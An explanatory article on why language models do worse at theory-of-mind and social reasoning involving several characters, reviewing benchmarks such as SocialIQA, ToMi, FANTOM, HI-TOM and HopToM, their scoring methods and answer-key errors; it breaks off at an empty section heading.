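# Why language models struggle with social reasoning about several characters, and what benchmarks show

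## What social reasoning about several characters involves, and how it is tested

Social reasoning means working out what other people know, want, believe and feel, and using that to predict what they will do. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, pick up some of this ability as they learn from huge amounts of text to predict how a text continues. They answer many questions about a single person in a story well, but in tests since 2022 they have done worse when a question depends on what several people know, want and believe about one another.

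Researchers disagree about why language models struggle with social reasoning about several characters. Training text may teach models a good deal about main characters and little about everyone else. Models may have the ability, but badly built tests or their own careless mistakes may hide it. They may do well only on test stories they recognise. Or they may lose track of which character knows what. Telling these explanations apart requires care about what the tests measure. Most of the tests are based on experiments that psychologists designed for children and, in one case, for a chimpanzee.

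### Theory of mind and social commonsense

Premack and Woodruff (1978) showed a chimpanzee named Sarah videotapes of a person struggling with a problem, such as bananas hanging out of reach, then pairs of photographs, one of which showed a solution. She picked the solution in 21 of the first 24 trials, and they took this as a sign that she had worked out what the person wanted. They defined having a theory of mind as attributing mental states to oneself and others. They chose the word "theory" because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because guesses about them yield predictions about behaviour. *Theory of mind* now means the ability to work out what others believe, know, want, intend or feel, and to predict what they will do.

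Social reasoning involves more than beliefs, but most benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions with agreed answers) concentrate on them, as Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) complain in *CoMMET*. Their paper draws on a psychological inventory of seven kinds of mental state: beliefs, desires, intentions, emotions, knowledge, what people can perceive, and what people mean when they are not speaking literally.

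*Social commonsense* is everyday knowledge of why people act as they do and how others are likely to react. *SocialIQA* (Sap, Rashkin and colleagues, 2019) tests it with about 38,000 multiple-choice questions. In one, Alex spills food on the floor, and the question is what Alex will want to do next. The answer is to mop up. Nobody in that story is mistaken about anything, so the reader only has to know how people usually behave. In another, Kai fetches Carson's tools because Carson cannot get them, and the question is how Carson feels. Kai is the *main character*, the person whose action the story describes. Carson is one of the *other participants*, the other people the action affects.

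Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2022) say in *Neural Theory-of-Mind?* that social commonsense and the ability to follow other people's beliefs are both necessary for theory of mind, but not sufficient even together. That seems right, and it is a reason to be wary of any single score called "theory of mind".

### The Sally-Anne test

Sally puts a ball in a basket and goes out. While she is away, Anne moves the ball to a box. Sally comes back and wants her ball. Where will she look?

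Sally will look for the ball in the basket because she did not see it moved to the box. She has a *false belief*, a belief that no longer matches the facts, usually because the character missed an event. Five-year-olds find it easy to say where Sally will look. Three-year-olds consistently pick the box, where the ball really is, as Saxe (2008) recounts in *1985 paper on the theory of mind*.

The belief has to be false because an observer can often predict what someone with a true belief will do without considering that person's mind, a point the philosopher Daniel Dennett and others raised in reply to the chimpanzee study. Bloom and German (2000), in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*, give the example of a hungry person searching for food when there is chocolate in a basket. An observer who knows where the chocolate is can predict that the person will look in the basket without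 considering what the person believes. Predictions based on the chocolate's location and on the person's belief differ only when the person is wrong about the location.

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner tested this reasoning in 1983 with a story about a boy called Maxi, whose mother moves his chocolate while he is at the playground. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the original experiment, none of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the right cupboard, compared with 57% of the four- to six-year-olds and 86% of the six- to nine-year-olds. *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?* (Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, 1985) simplified the story so that autistic children could follow it, and this version, with Sally and Anne, became the standard one. Autistic children systematically failed it, while children with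 Down syndrome passed despite lower IQ scores. Other groups have replicated the finding many times.

Bloom and German thought the test was given too much weight. To pass, a child has to follow two characters, realise that Sally could not have seen the move, remember both the old place and the new one, and understand that the question is where Sally *will* look, not where she *should*. A child who understands other minds can still fail at any of these steps. Children also show this understanding well before they pass the test. When two-year-olds ask a parent for help reaching a toy on a high shelf, they are more likely to name the toy and point to it if the parent was out of the room when it was put there. Bloom and German concluded that passing the test is strong evidence that a child understands other minds, but that failing it is only weak evidence that the child does not.

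A correct answer to the original Maxi story is weaker evidence of social reasoning in a language model than in a child. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that stories like it are all over the internet with their answers attached, so the model may be recalling the answer.

### Three people and one set of keys

Questions can also involve beliefs about other people's beliefs. The *order of belief* is the number of beliefs nested this way. "Ann thinks the ball is in the box" is first order, and "Ann thinks Bob thinks the ball is in the box" is second order. A question of plain fact has order zero. The classic second-order story involves an ice-cream van, and *Exploring the Role of Theory of Mind in Moral Judgment* describes a version of it. Two children see the van in the park. Each later hears separately that it has moved to the church, and neither knows that the other has heard. The test question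 is where one child thinks the other will go for ice cream. The correct answer is the park, although both children know the van is at the church.

Tests for models go to higher orders. *HI-TOM* (2023), a benchmark of Sally-Anne-like stories, runs from order zero to order four, which is about where Premack and Woodruff thought people start to feel uncomfortable. Published orders for the same sentence can differ by one because papers count them differently. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2024) counts "I think you believe that she knows" as third order. Arslan, Taatgen and Verbrugge's *Five-Year-Olds’ Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks* (2017) does not count the person doing the thinking, which would make the sentence second order.

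Keeping track of who saw what is already awkward with three people and two moves. Ruth, Omar and Lena share an office and one set of keys. Ruth puts the keys in the drawer while Omar watches. Lena then arrives, and Ruth goes out for coffee. Omar moves the keys to the shelf while Lena watches, then goes home. Lena picks up the keys, and Ruth returns just in time to see her put them in a box. So Lena missed the first event, Ruth the second and Omar the third.

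The table is based on the assumption that people keep believing what they last saw until something changes their minds, and that they expect others to do the same.

| Event | Who sees it | Keys are in or on | Ruth thinks | Omar thinks | Lena thinks | Omar thinks Ruth thinks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ruth puts the keys in the drawer | Ruth, Omar | drawer | drawer | drawer | no belief yet | drawer |
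| 2. Omar moves them to the shelf | Omar, Lena | shelf | drawer | shelf | shelf | drawer |
| 3. Lena drops them into the box | Lena, Ruth | box | box | shelf | box | drawer |

By the end, a reader needs three different places to answer questions about one set of keys. The keys are in the box, but Omar thinks they are on the shelf. He also mistakenly thinks Ruth believes they are in the drawer, because he was there when she put them in it and doesn't know that she came back.

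The third hiding place helps whoever marks the test tell two mistakes apart. The usual second-order story has only two places, and Arslan and colleagues note that a child who gives the wrong one might be reporting either where the object really is or what the other character really believes. Their version moves the object again, to a third place, while both characters are out of the room, so the two mistakes produce different answers. In the keys story, "shelf" would show that someone had stopped at Omar's own belief, but "box" would still be ambiguous.

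Each person added to a story adds a belief to track, because that person may have missed something the others saw. Each pair of people adds two more, such as what Ruth thinks Omar thinks and what Omar thinks Ruth thinks. With *n* people and one fact, there are *n* first-order beliefs and *n*(*n* − 1) second-order beliefs. Three people therefore have 3 first-order and 6 second-order beliefs, while five people have 5 and 20. Adding one person to a group of *n* adds one first-order belief and 2*n* second-order beliefs.

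These counts overstate the work, because many of the beliefs coincide. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring the remaining work by a stacked question's *effective order*, the number of distinct events that settle its layers. If the question has *k* layers and *s*ᵢ is the latest event in the story that settles layer *i*, the effective order is the size of the set {*s*₁, …, *s*ₖ}, which can be anything from 1 to *k*.

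The question "Where does Omar think Ruth thinks the keys are?" has two layers. Event 2 determines where Omar thinks the keys are. Event 1 determines where he thinks Ruth thinks they are, because it is the last event he knows she saw. The two layers depend on different events, so the effective order is 2. For "Where does Omar think Lena thinks the keys are?", event 2 determines both layers, so the effective order is 1. A reader who ignored Lena and reported Omar's own belief would still answer correctly. Three of the six second-order questions the story allows are like this.

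| Second-order belief at the end | Place | Settling events | Effective order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omar thinks Ruth thinks | drawer | 2, then 1 | 2 |
| Ruth thinks Omar thinks | drawer | 3, then 1 | 2 |
| Lena thinks Omar thinks | shelf | 3, then 2 | 2 |
| Omar thinks Lena thinks | shelf | 2 | 1 |
| Ruth thinks Lena thinks | box | 3 | 1 |
| Lena thinks Ruth thinks | box | 3 | 1 |

### How researchers score the answers

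Many tests are multiple choice, so their scores are best compared with the *chance level*, the score expected from blind guessing. SocialIQA offers three options, so chance is 33.3%. Questions in ToMi, a set of computer-generated moved-object stories, have two possible answers, so chance is 50%. A score of 55% would be about 22 points above chance on SocialIQA but only 5 points above it on ToMi.

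Open-ended questions give a model no options to guess from, but the replies need grading. For *FANTOM*, a benchmark of conversations, Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2023) use a computer to compare each reply with two reference answers, one containing only what the absent character could know and the other containing what the whole group knew. A correct reply should be closer to the first. Because gibberish can also be closer to it by chance, they measure word overlap as well. Chen and colleagues use another language model to grade replies, after checking that its verdicts agree with those of human experts.

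Some researchers give credit only when every answer in a set is right. Kim and colleagues ask about the same piece of information in six ways, and their strictest score requires all six answers to be right. The idea is that someone who really understands what a character knows should still answer correctly when the wording changes. This requirement lowers scores. A respondent who gets each question right 90% of the time, with random mistakes, would get all six right only 53% of the time. All-correct scores and per-question scores are therefore not comparable, even on the same benchmark.

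A *human baseline* is the score people get on the same questions, and it depends heavily on who they were and what they were allowed to do. For SocialIQA, three crowd workers answered each question in two samples of 900, and reached 87% and 84%. For FANTOM, graduate students in computer science answered 32 sets of questions with the same instructions as the models. For HopToM, You et al. tested people on three of the benchmark's stories and did not let them reread the text while answering. Models can normally see the whole story while they answer, so this kind of baseline measures people's memory as much as their social reasoning.

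*Factual control questions* are questions about the same story that a respondent can answer without considering anyone's mind, such as where the keys are now or where they were at the start. They identify respondents who have not followed the plot. In the ice-cream study, children heard the second-order question only after passing a memory question and a question about where the van really was. But a control that is much easier than the belief question proves little, because the belief question might be harder for reasons unrelated to minds.

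The psychologist Debbie Zaitchik introduced a better-matched control in 1990. Sally puts the ball in the basket and takes a Polaroid of it, Anne moves the ball to the box, and the child has to say where the ball will be in the picture. The photograph is out of date in the same way as Sally's belief, but the child can answer without thinking about what Sally believes. Autistic children pass the photograph question and fail the belief question, which suggests a specific difficulty with beliefs. Three-year-olds fail both, so Bloom and German argue that their failure on the belief question doesn't show the same specific difficulty.

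Another setting to check when models are tested is how much the model may write before it answers. In *direct answering*, it answers at once. In *chain-of-thought prompting*, the prompt asks it to write out steps first. A *reasoning model*, also called a model with extended thinking, is trained to produce a long chain of reasoning before it answers. In the keys story, a model that may write first can draw up the table of events and read the answer, "drawer", off it, while a model that must answer directly has to reach that answer without notes.

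### The main kinds of test

Most of these tests are story-based, meaning the model reads a finished account and answers questions about it as an outsider. In an interactive test, the model takes part and researchers score its behavior. Van Duijn and colleagues describe Decrypto, a word-guessing game for several players that includes classic psychology experiments, and EgoSocialArena, which also uses games.

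| Kind of test | Examples | What it asks |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday-situation questions | SocialIQA | Why did someone do this, what will they want to do next, and how will the others feel? |
| Moved-object stories | Sally-Anne, ToMi | Where will a person who missed the move look for the object? |
| Conversations that people join and leave | FANTOM | What does someone who stepped out believe about the matter the others discussed, and who knows the truth? |
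| Stacked beliefs | HI-TOM, HopToM | Where does one person think another person thinks the object is, and so on up the stack? |
| Games and live tasks | Decrypto, EgoSocialArena | What should the model do next, given what a partner or opponent knows and is likely to do? |

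## The view that training text teaches models about main characters and little about everyone else

*Neural Theory-of-Mind?* (Sap and colleagues, 2022) was the first clear report that large language models struggle to reason about what several people want, feel and believe. It tested OpenAI's GPT-3, one of the largest models at the time, which could write stories that were very hard to tell from human ones. Sap and colleagues suspected that models struggle because most of the text they learn from follows one person at a time.

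### The babysitter and the parent

In their first experiment, they gave GPT-3 the 1,954 questions in the public development set of the SocialIQA benchmark. The questions cover nine kinds of inference. Six concern the main character: why they acted, what they had to do first, what they are like, what happens to them, how they feel and what they want next. The other three concern what happens to the other participants, how they feel and what they want next. In total, 1,413 questions are about main characters and 541 are about other participants.

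Sap and colleagues computed the probability GPT-3 assigned to each option as a continuation of the story and question, and counted the most probable option as its answer. They put up to 35 solved questions of the same kind at the start of the prompt. At best, GPT-3 got 55% right, more than 30 points below people. Going from 10 solved questions to 35 raised accuracy by only one point, and the largest version of GPT-3 did only slightly better than the smaller ones. GPT-3 did 5 to 15 points better on questions about the main character than on questions about other participants.

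In one story, Aubrey earns extra money over the summer by babysitting Tracy's children. GPT-3 had to choose what Tracy would want to do next from three options: save up for a vacation, let Aubrey know she is appreciated, or pay off her college tuition. It chose the vacation. Saving would make sense for Aubrey, who earned the money and might well have tuition to pay too, but Tracy has a reason to be grateful. GPT-3 seems to have applied a common use of extra earnings to the wrong person.

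SocialIQA contains such traps by design. When Sap and colleagues built it in 2019, they had crowd workers answer a different question about the same story, then used those answers as wrong options for the original question. A model that looks for whatever fits the story, without checking whom the question is about, is likely to choose them. BERT-large, a much smaller model from before GPT-3, made the same mistake. In one story Alex beats a stronger player at arm wrestling, and BERT-large answered that Alex would feel "ashamed". It had already trained on about 33,000 SocialIQA questions, many of which require telling the participants apart, so a shortage of relevant examples is probably not the whole cause.

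The gap between main characters and others also comes from comparing different kinds of questions. In SocialIQA, questions about motives, preparations and personality are only about main characters. Of the nine kinds of question, GPT-3 did worst on those about what someone needed to do beforehand. These are always about the main character, so a lack of text about minor characters can't explain that result. People may also find questions about other participants harder, but SocialIQA has only one human score for all its questions, so we can't tell.

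### Where James will look for the beans

SocialIQA questions rarely involve false beliefs, so Sap and colleagues ran a second experiment with ToMi. The program that generates ToMi's stories picks the participants, an object and some containers, has someone move the object, and adds irrelevant events and remarks, such as that a character likes the pumpkin. In one story, Jackson and James are in a playroom with beans in a treasure chest. James leaves, Jackson moves the beans to the pantry, and James later enters the living room. The belief question is where James will look for the beans, and the answer is the treasure chest. ToMi also includes factual control questions. Before the experiment, Sap and colleagues removed about 14% of the generated stories because the answer key assumed that characters knew things they could not have known.

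GPT-3 got 90 to 100% of the factual questions right but only 55 to 60% of the belief questions, where random guessing would score 50%. It again answered directly, after seeing between 2 and 24 solved examples. With around four examples, it tended to name the last place the object had gone, and it answered "the pantry" to the question about James. Always naming the last place would score 58% without considering anyone's beliefs, because 778 of the 1,342 belief questions concern someone who was there for the move and the rest concern someone who missed it. GPT-3's score is therefore hardly evidence that it followed beliefs.

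The factual questions show that GPT-3 could follow where things went, but they are a weak control. *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (2023) criticizes ToMi partly for its heavy demands on memory, because a reader has to track several places and people at once, but a reader needs only the last move to say where the beans are now. Later researchers have matched belief questions with harder factual ones.

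### How training text could leave people out

Language models learn mostly from books, news articles, encyclopedia entries and other documents for a general audience, which Sap and colleagues call *static text*. Readers combine such text with what they already know about people, but a model has only the text. Sap and colleagues gave several reasons why static text might teach a model little about other minds.

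Writers leave out what their readers already know. The philosopher Paul Grice observed that people normally give as much information as the listener needs and no more. The resulting skew in text is called *reporting bias*. A writer who mentions that Aubrey babysat for Tracy all summer doesn't need to add that Tracy was grateful. Readers infer the gratitude, so it never appears in the text the model learns from.

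Text also omits a writer's reasons for choosing some words over others. Suppose someone asks where Taylor lives and gets the answer "Somewhere in the U.S." The listener will infer that the speaker doesn't know the city or doesn't want to name it, since a more exact answer would otherwise have been easy to give. A model is trained on the speaker's words, but not on the intention behind them or the alternatives the speaker rejected. It also misses how people reacted. In conversation, a speaker tries again when a listener looks puzzled or asks a question. A book doesn't include its readers' reactions, so a model learns from clear and confusing passages as if readers had understood both equally well.

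None of this explains why models would find main characters easier than other people. Sap and colleagues explain that with *centering theory*, a 1995 account of how texts hold together. They take it to imply that most text, at any given moment, describes one protagonist and that person's relation to their surroundings. Writers are therefore more likely to describe the main character's thoughts and feelings, and may only mention other people. In a story about Aubrey's summer, a writer might leave out Tracy's gratitude both because it is obvious and because the story is about Aubrey.

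This account is plausible and fits earlier work in which other researchers used GPT-3 to generate social commonsense about protagonists. But Sap and colleagues offered it as speculation. They did not measure how often training text describes the minds of minor characters, or whether models do worse on the people and situations that the text rarely covers. The web also contains a good deal of text unlike an encyclopedia, such as advice columns and forum threads where people complain at length about how someone else behaved and strangers guess what that person was thinking.

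### The trouble with pronouns

Sap and colleagues saw another possible reason for GPT-3's low SocialIQA score. Writers tend to refer to main characters with pronouns and to minor characters by name, and a model might fail to work out who "they" or "her" refers to. That would be a language problem, and the model might understand the people well once it knew who each pronoun referred to.

GPT-3 did badly on ToMi's stories even though they contain no pronouns, so pronouns can't explain the whole difficulty. Pronouns don't explain the babysitting mistake very well either, because the story names both Aubrey and Tracy and the answer GPT-3 chose contains no pronoun.

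But ToMi provides little evidence for the main-character explanation, because its stories only list entrances, exits and moves, with no obvious protagonist. GPT-3's failure on them fits the broader claim that models learn social reasoning poorly from static text, but it fits several other explanations equally well.

### What happened when models improved

In 2022 Sap and colleagues argued that making models bigger was probably not the most effective way to give them social intelligence, and guessed that models larger than GPT-3 would not do drastically better. Their appendix already contained some evidence against that guess, since Google's much larger PaLM scored 73% on SocialIQA. In 2019 they had estimated that BERT-large would need nearly a million training questions to pass 80% on the benchmark. In March 2023 GPT-4 came within a point of 80% without any solved examples in its prompt.

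| Model | Year of test | How it answered | SocialIQA score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2022 | Directly, each option scored separately, 35 solved examples | 55% | Sap and colleagues |
| PaLM | 2022 | Up to five solved examples | 73% | Sap and colleagues |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | Directly, all options shown, 400 questions | 79% | Sap and colleagues |
| GPT-4, later version | 2025 | Directly, all options shown | 81% | Mousavi and colleagues |
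| o1-preview | 2025 | Reasoning model, all options shown | 80% | Mousavi and colleagues |
| People | 2019 | Sample of 900 questions | 87% | Sap and colleagues |

The remaining gap between models and people is largely due to bad questions. For *Garbage In, Reasoning Out?*, Mousavi, Cecchinato and colleagues (2025) had two researchers review all 1,954 questions in the development set, and they found faults in 576, or about 29%. On the rest, GPT-4 scored 90% and o1-preview 92%. People scored 87%, but on a sample that still included the faulty questions. Some of GPT-4's improvement may also come from having seen the questions before, since OpenAI acknowledged that its training data included part of a collection containing them.

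The way researchers score the answers matters almost as much as the model. Borchmann (2024), in *In Case You Missed It*, tested 12 base models, which are trained only to continue text. They got between 49% and 58% on SocialIQA when each option was scored separately, as in the GPT-3 experiment, and between 60% and 79% when the prompt included all the options. Llama 3 70B, a model from 2024, went from 51% to 73%, so by the older method it looked no better than GPT-3 at its best. Borchmann argues that researchers, including Sap and colleagues, had seen a lack of social commonsense that was partly a product of the scoring.

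That is a fair criticism of how people read the scores of later base models, but it doesn't explain GPT-3's poor performance. When Sap and colleagues showed GPT-3 all the options in 2023, it did no better than chance.

So models have largely overcome the difficulty that SocialIQA measured. It is unclear whether size alone explains the improvement, because the newer models were also trained on instructions and on people's ratings of their replies. Sap and colleagues noted that such training is closer to conversation than static text is, which would fit their theory. Their ToMi results fit it less well. In the same 2023 tests, GPT-4 answered only 59% of ToMi's belief questions correctly, about the same as GPT-3 when given solved examples. SocialIQA scores rose without a similar rise on ToMi, which we would not expect if a single shortage in the training text caused both weaknesses.

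### The main-character gap after 2022

A model can improve overall and still do worse on other participants than on main characters. Every model in the 2023 tests had this gap, and GPT-4's was 7 points. GPT-4's prompt included all the answer options, so scoring each option separately can't explain its gap.

The sample was small, though. If its 400 questions had the same mix as the full set, only about 110 of them concerned other participants, and the margin of error on a 7-point gap would be about 9 points either way. The gap was in the same direction for all the models, which is some evidence that it is real, but they all answered the same 400 questions, so their results are not independent. The original gap for GPT-3 was measured on the whole development set and is much less likely to be due to chance.

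Faulty questions might also explain part of the gap. The faults Mousavi and colleagues found include items that assign an action to the wrong participant or leave unclear who is meant. Such faults could easily be more common in questions about participants other than the main character. Their audit doesn't report scores by character, so it doesn't show whether the gap would remain without the faulty questions.

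Nobody appears to have repeated the main-character comparison on a model from 2025 or 2026. The closest later test is *OpenToM* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), which uses stories about a *mover*, who does something with an object, and an *observer*, who may or may not see it. In one story, Amy wrongly thinks Sam hates rubber ducks, so she hides one in her backpack to be considerate. Sam loves the duck and sees her take it. To judge how Sam feels, a reader has to set aside Amy's good intentions, because Sam doesn't know about them. The models tested in the winter of 2023–24, including GPT-4 Turbo, were much worse at questions about characters' attitudes than at some questions about where objects were. Their performance also depended on whether a question was about the mover or the observer, but neither role was consistently easier.

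A newer result suggests a different bias. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) tested the base model Olmo2 13b on stories in which one person puts a book somewhere and another moves it. The model had to complete sentences such as "The person who put the book in the box was". It tended to favour the person who had moved the book, even when the right answer was the person who had put it there first. The model confused the two people, but it did not favour the one whose belief the story is designed to test. Its bias could equally have been towards whoever acted last.

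Researchers could better test the main-character explanation by asking about both Aubrey and Tracy with the same set of options, then rewriting the story so that it follows Tracy as she looks for a babysitter. If Sap and colleagues are right, the model should do better on questions about Tracy and worse on questions about Aubrey after the rewrite. If it keeps making mistakes about the same person, the mistakes have another cause.

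### Social commonsense in 2026

The best models now do about as well as people on SocialIQA, which raises the question of whether a high score predicts other social skills. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) tested 23 open-weight models on SocialIQA and three other commonsense benchmarks. They then checked whether the scores predicted performance on eight further tasks, after controlling for model size and general ability. The commonsense scores were most useful for predicting performance on false-belief questions and on a test of whether physical events make sense. They were much less useful for emotion and sarcasm, even though those seem closer to SocialIQA's subject. Some of the tasks were tiny (the emotion test had 31 questions), so the weak results may partly be noise. Even so, a good SocialIQA score seems to be poor evidence of general social skill.

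SoMBench, from the July 2026 technical report *ZenGen*, is much broader. Its 3,481 items are based on 284 scenarios and cover 71 types of task, from working out beliefs to bargaining and judging breaches of social norms. The best of 20 models, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 72%, followed by GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 at 69%. The weakest, Qwen3 8B, scored 43%. The results don't include a human score, and the test description doesn't specify how long the models could reason before answering.

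About half of the final items in SoMBench are harder rewrites of its questions and stories, chosen with a preference for ones that models got wrong, so the 72% score shouldn't be read as a step back from SocialIQA. The question format also makes a large difference. Models averaged 94% on questions with one correct option, which is SocialIQA's format, but 56% when they had to pick every correct option and no wrong ones. These averages should be treated with some caution because the published figures don't quite agree. Weighted by the number of items, the averages for the four question formats come to 69%, while the averages for short and long stories are both about 59%.

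SoMBench does not score main characters and other participants separately, but it does show that models still struggle with some everyday social knowledge when the questions are hard. On recognising which social norm applies, probably the task most similar to SocialIQA, models averaged 52% and the best scored 70%. They did worse at noticing inconsistent beliefs (41%) and predicting how a conflict would escalate (44%). Scores varied most on following two people's states of mind in both directions, where Claude Opus 4.8 scored 79% and the weakest model 29%.

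## The view that models have the ability and that tests or slips hide it

Faulty questions and scoring methods lowered models' marks on SocialIQA, and some researchers suspect that the same happens in tests of belief. On this view, models can work out what other people believe, but lose marks through bad tests, excessive caution or occasional slips. Psychologists similarly distinguish *competence*, what someone can do, from *performance*, what they do on a given occasion.

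### False beliefs with matched controls

Kosinski (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, gave models a story in which Sam finds a bag labelled "chocolate". The bag is full of popcorn, but she doesn't look inside. The models then had to continue two sentences, one in which Sam opens the bag and sees what it is full of, and one in which she calls a friend to say what she has found a bag of. In 1,000 attempts at each, GPT-4 always wrote "popcorn" for what Sam sees and "chocolate" for what she tells her friend.

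A model could get this right by always answering as if the character were mistaken. Kosinski therefore added three versions in which Sam's belief is true. In one she looks inside, in another the label is correct, and in the third a cousin tells her about the popcorn and she believes it. GPT-4 nearly always had Sam tell her friend about popcorn in these versions, but it still wrote "chocolate" 11.5% of the time when she had looked inside. Kosinski also swapped the popcorn and the chocolate in all four versions, to catch models that favour one word regardless of the story.

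Half of the 40 tasks were about misleading containers and half were about moved objects. A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote the original stories in August 2021, just before the models' training data ended. A model solved a task only if it got all 16 answers right, two for each of the eight versions. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about the same as six-year-olds in past studies. GPT-3.5 and the last version of GPT-3 solved 20%, and older models solved none.

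Like FANTOM's strictest score, the 16-answer rule lets a few slips lower the result a lot. If mistakes are random, a model needs about 98% accuracy on individual answers to solve 75% of the tasks. But a more lenient rule would have passed models that don't track beliefs at all, since a model that always names the real contents gets 14 of the 16 answers right in the popcorn task. GPT-4 clearly did more than name the real contents, and some of its failures may have been slips.

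In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) replied that GPT-4 could have learned the pattern of false-belief stories, perhaps because its developers had trained it on such stories. Changing the characters and snacks doesn't rule this out if the structure stays the same.

### Caution that looks like ignorance

In one test story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa comes round, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will get new ones. When asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, GPT-4 tended to reply that the story didn't make this clear. The expected answer is no, since a friend would be unlikely to say this if she knew.

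Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, used this story in a test of *faux pas*, remarks that people make without realising they shouldn't. The researchers ran five tests, each in 15 separate chats per model, and compared the results with those of 250 adults. GPT-4 did worse than people only on the faux pas test. It did better than people at understanding irony, hints and "strange stories", which involve things like misdirection. On false beliefs, both people and models got almost everything right. The researchers also wrote new items with the same logic as the published ones, and GPT-4 did about equally well on both.

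The researchers considered three explanations for the faux pas result. GPT-4 might be unable to infer that Lisa didn't know. It might think of several possibilities without finding any more likely than the others. Or it might know which was likeliest but be too cautious to commit to an answer. To test these explanations, they asked whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or didn't know, and GPT-4 gave the right answer every time. They suspect its caution was a side effect of training meant to stop models from making things up.

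A model that always assumed ignorance would also get a perfect score on the reworded question. To check for this, Strachan and colleagues wrote new stories in three versions, in which a remark suggested that the speaker knew, suggested that the speaker didn't know, or was neutral. They gave these to the models and to another 900 people. GPT-4's answers shifted in the right direction, and it was unsure about 42 of 90 neutral stories, compared with 6 of 90 where the speaker seemed not to know. LLaMA2-70B, an open-weight model that had beaten people on the original test, answered much the same way whether the remark was neutral or suggested knowledge, so its near-perfect score probably came from a tendency to assume ignorance.

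The faux pas result is the clearest evidence that a test can hide an ability, because GPT-4's score rose from failing to perfect when only the question changed. Its original answer was also defensible, since the story never states what Lisa knew. But such caution doesn't explain most failures on moved-object stories. GPT-3, for example, gave a definite wrong answer when it said James would look for the beans in the pantry.

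### Adult-level scores on stacked beliefs

Street, Siy and colleagues (2026) tested longer chains of mental states in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*. They wrote seven stories of about 200 words, each with three to five characters and 20 statements to judge true or false. Half the statements were about what characters thought or felt about one another, from order two to order six by the researchers' own count. The other half were factual statements of similar length and complexity. The researchers collected 29,259 human responses, with each person judging one statement.

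GPT-4 judged 89% of the statements about minds correctly, compared with 90% for people. GPT-4 scored about 6 points lower on these statements than on the factual ones, and people scored about 7 points lower, so the drop was no larger for GPT-4 than for people. Google's Flan-PaLM scored 84%. The other three models scored between 50% and 59%, and guessing would score 50%.

Street and colleagues counted whichever answer most people chose for each statement as the human answer, so the human figure is not a typical person's score. If 70% of people judged each statement correctly, the human score would be 100%. GPT-4 therefore came close to the majority's score, which is usually harder to match than an individual's.

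Street and colleagues also report that GPT-4 scored higher than adults at order six, 93% to 82%. The difference was six answers out of 56, which was not statistically significant by their own test. The 56 answers came from only 14 statements, each presented under four conditions. At order five, adults scored significantly higher than GPT-4, 98% to 82%.

All three studies tested models that are now old:

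| Study | Models | When tested | How they answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosinski | GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and nine older or smaller models | June to November 2023 | Directly, by continuing a sentence |
| Strachan and colleagues | GPT-4, GPT-3.5, LLaMA2-70B | April to November 2023 | In their own words, in a chat |
| Street and colleagues | GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Flan-PaLM, PaLM, LaMDA | February 2023 to January 2024 | Directly, true or false |

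More recent models also do well on simple belief questions. In October 2026, You and colleagues reported results for HopToM's written stories, using open-ended questions and chain-of-thought prompting. On first-order questions, Gemini 3 Flash scored 98%, GPT-6 Sol 94%, Claude Opus 5.5 93% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 76%. All four did much worse on questions with more layers of belief, and those are the results that people who think tests hide an ability most need to explain.

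### What a wrong answer key does to a score

A mistake in the answer key can reward the error that the test is meant to catch. Suppose the answer key for the story about the office keys gave "box" as the place where Omar thinks they are. A reader who followed the story and answered "shelf" would be marked wrong, while a model that ignored Omar's belief and gave the keys' real location would be marked right.

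Wrong keys also make good and bad models look more alike. Take a test with two possible answers per question, and let *a* be the share of questions a model really gets right and *e* the share with a wrong key. If the two kinds of error are independent, the model's expected score is

*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*.

If the answer key is wrong for 20% of the questions, a perfect reasoner scores 80%, a model that is right 90% of the time scores 74%, and a guesser still scores 50%.

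In an appendix, You and colleagues report that the HI-TOM benchmark's answer key is inconsistent. Each of the 600 questions appears twice, once with a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning and once without. The prompt can't change where a character thinks an object is, but for 138 questions the two copies have different official answers. Anyone who gives the same answer to both copies of one of these questions loses at least one mark. The last column of the table shows the highest score such a respondent could get if both copies counted and the key had no other faults.

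| Order of belief | Questions | Conflicting answers | Highest consistent score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 120 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 120 | 35 | 85% |
| 3 | 120 | 48 | 80% |
| 4 | 120 | 55 | 77% |

A flawless reasoner would thus score lower as beliefs became more deeply nested. This weakens the case for citing falling scores, as researchers often do, as evidence that models can't handle nested beliefs. But the conflicting answers can't account for scores far below 77%. Models also do worse at higher orders on HopToM, where You and colleagues checked the answers to the main questions by hand.

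ToMi has a similar problem. You et al. wrote a program that works out who believes what by applying the same rules to every story, and compared its answers with the official ones on 1,998 second-order questions. The program matched the official answers on all 550 questions labelled as needing theory of mind, but on only 68.0% of the 1,448 labelled as not needing it, which should be easier. Someone who reasoned exactly like the program would score about 77% overall.

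Some mismatches may not be mistakes in the answer key, since the program's rules are also a choice about what characters would assume. But You and colleagues point out that other researchers had already reported in 2021 that ToMi had inconsistent labels. These errors do little to explain GPT-3's score of 55 to 60%, because Sap and colleagues removed the faulty stories they found before testing the model.

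### Same answers, different reasoning

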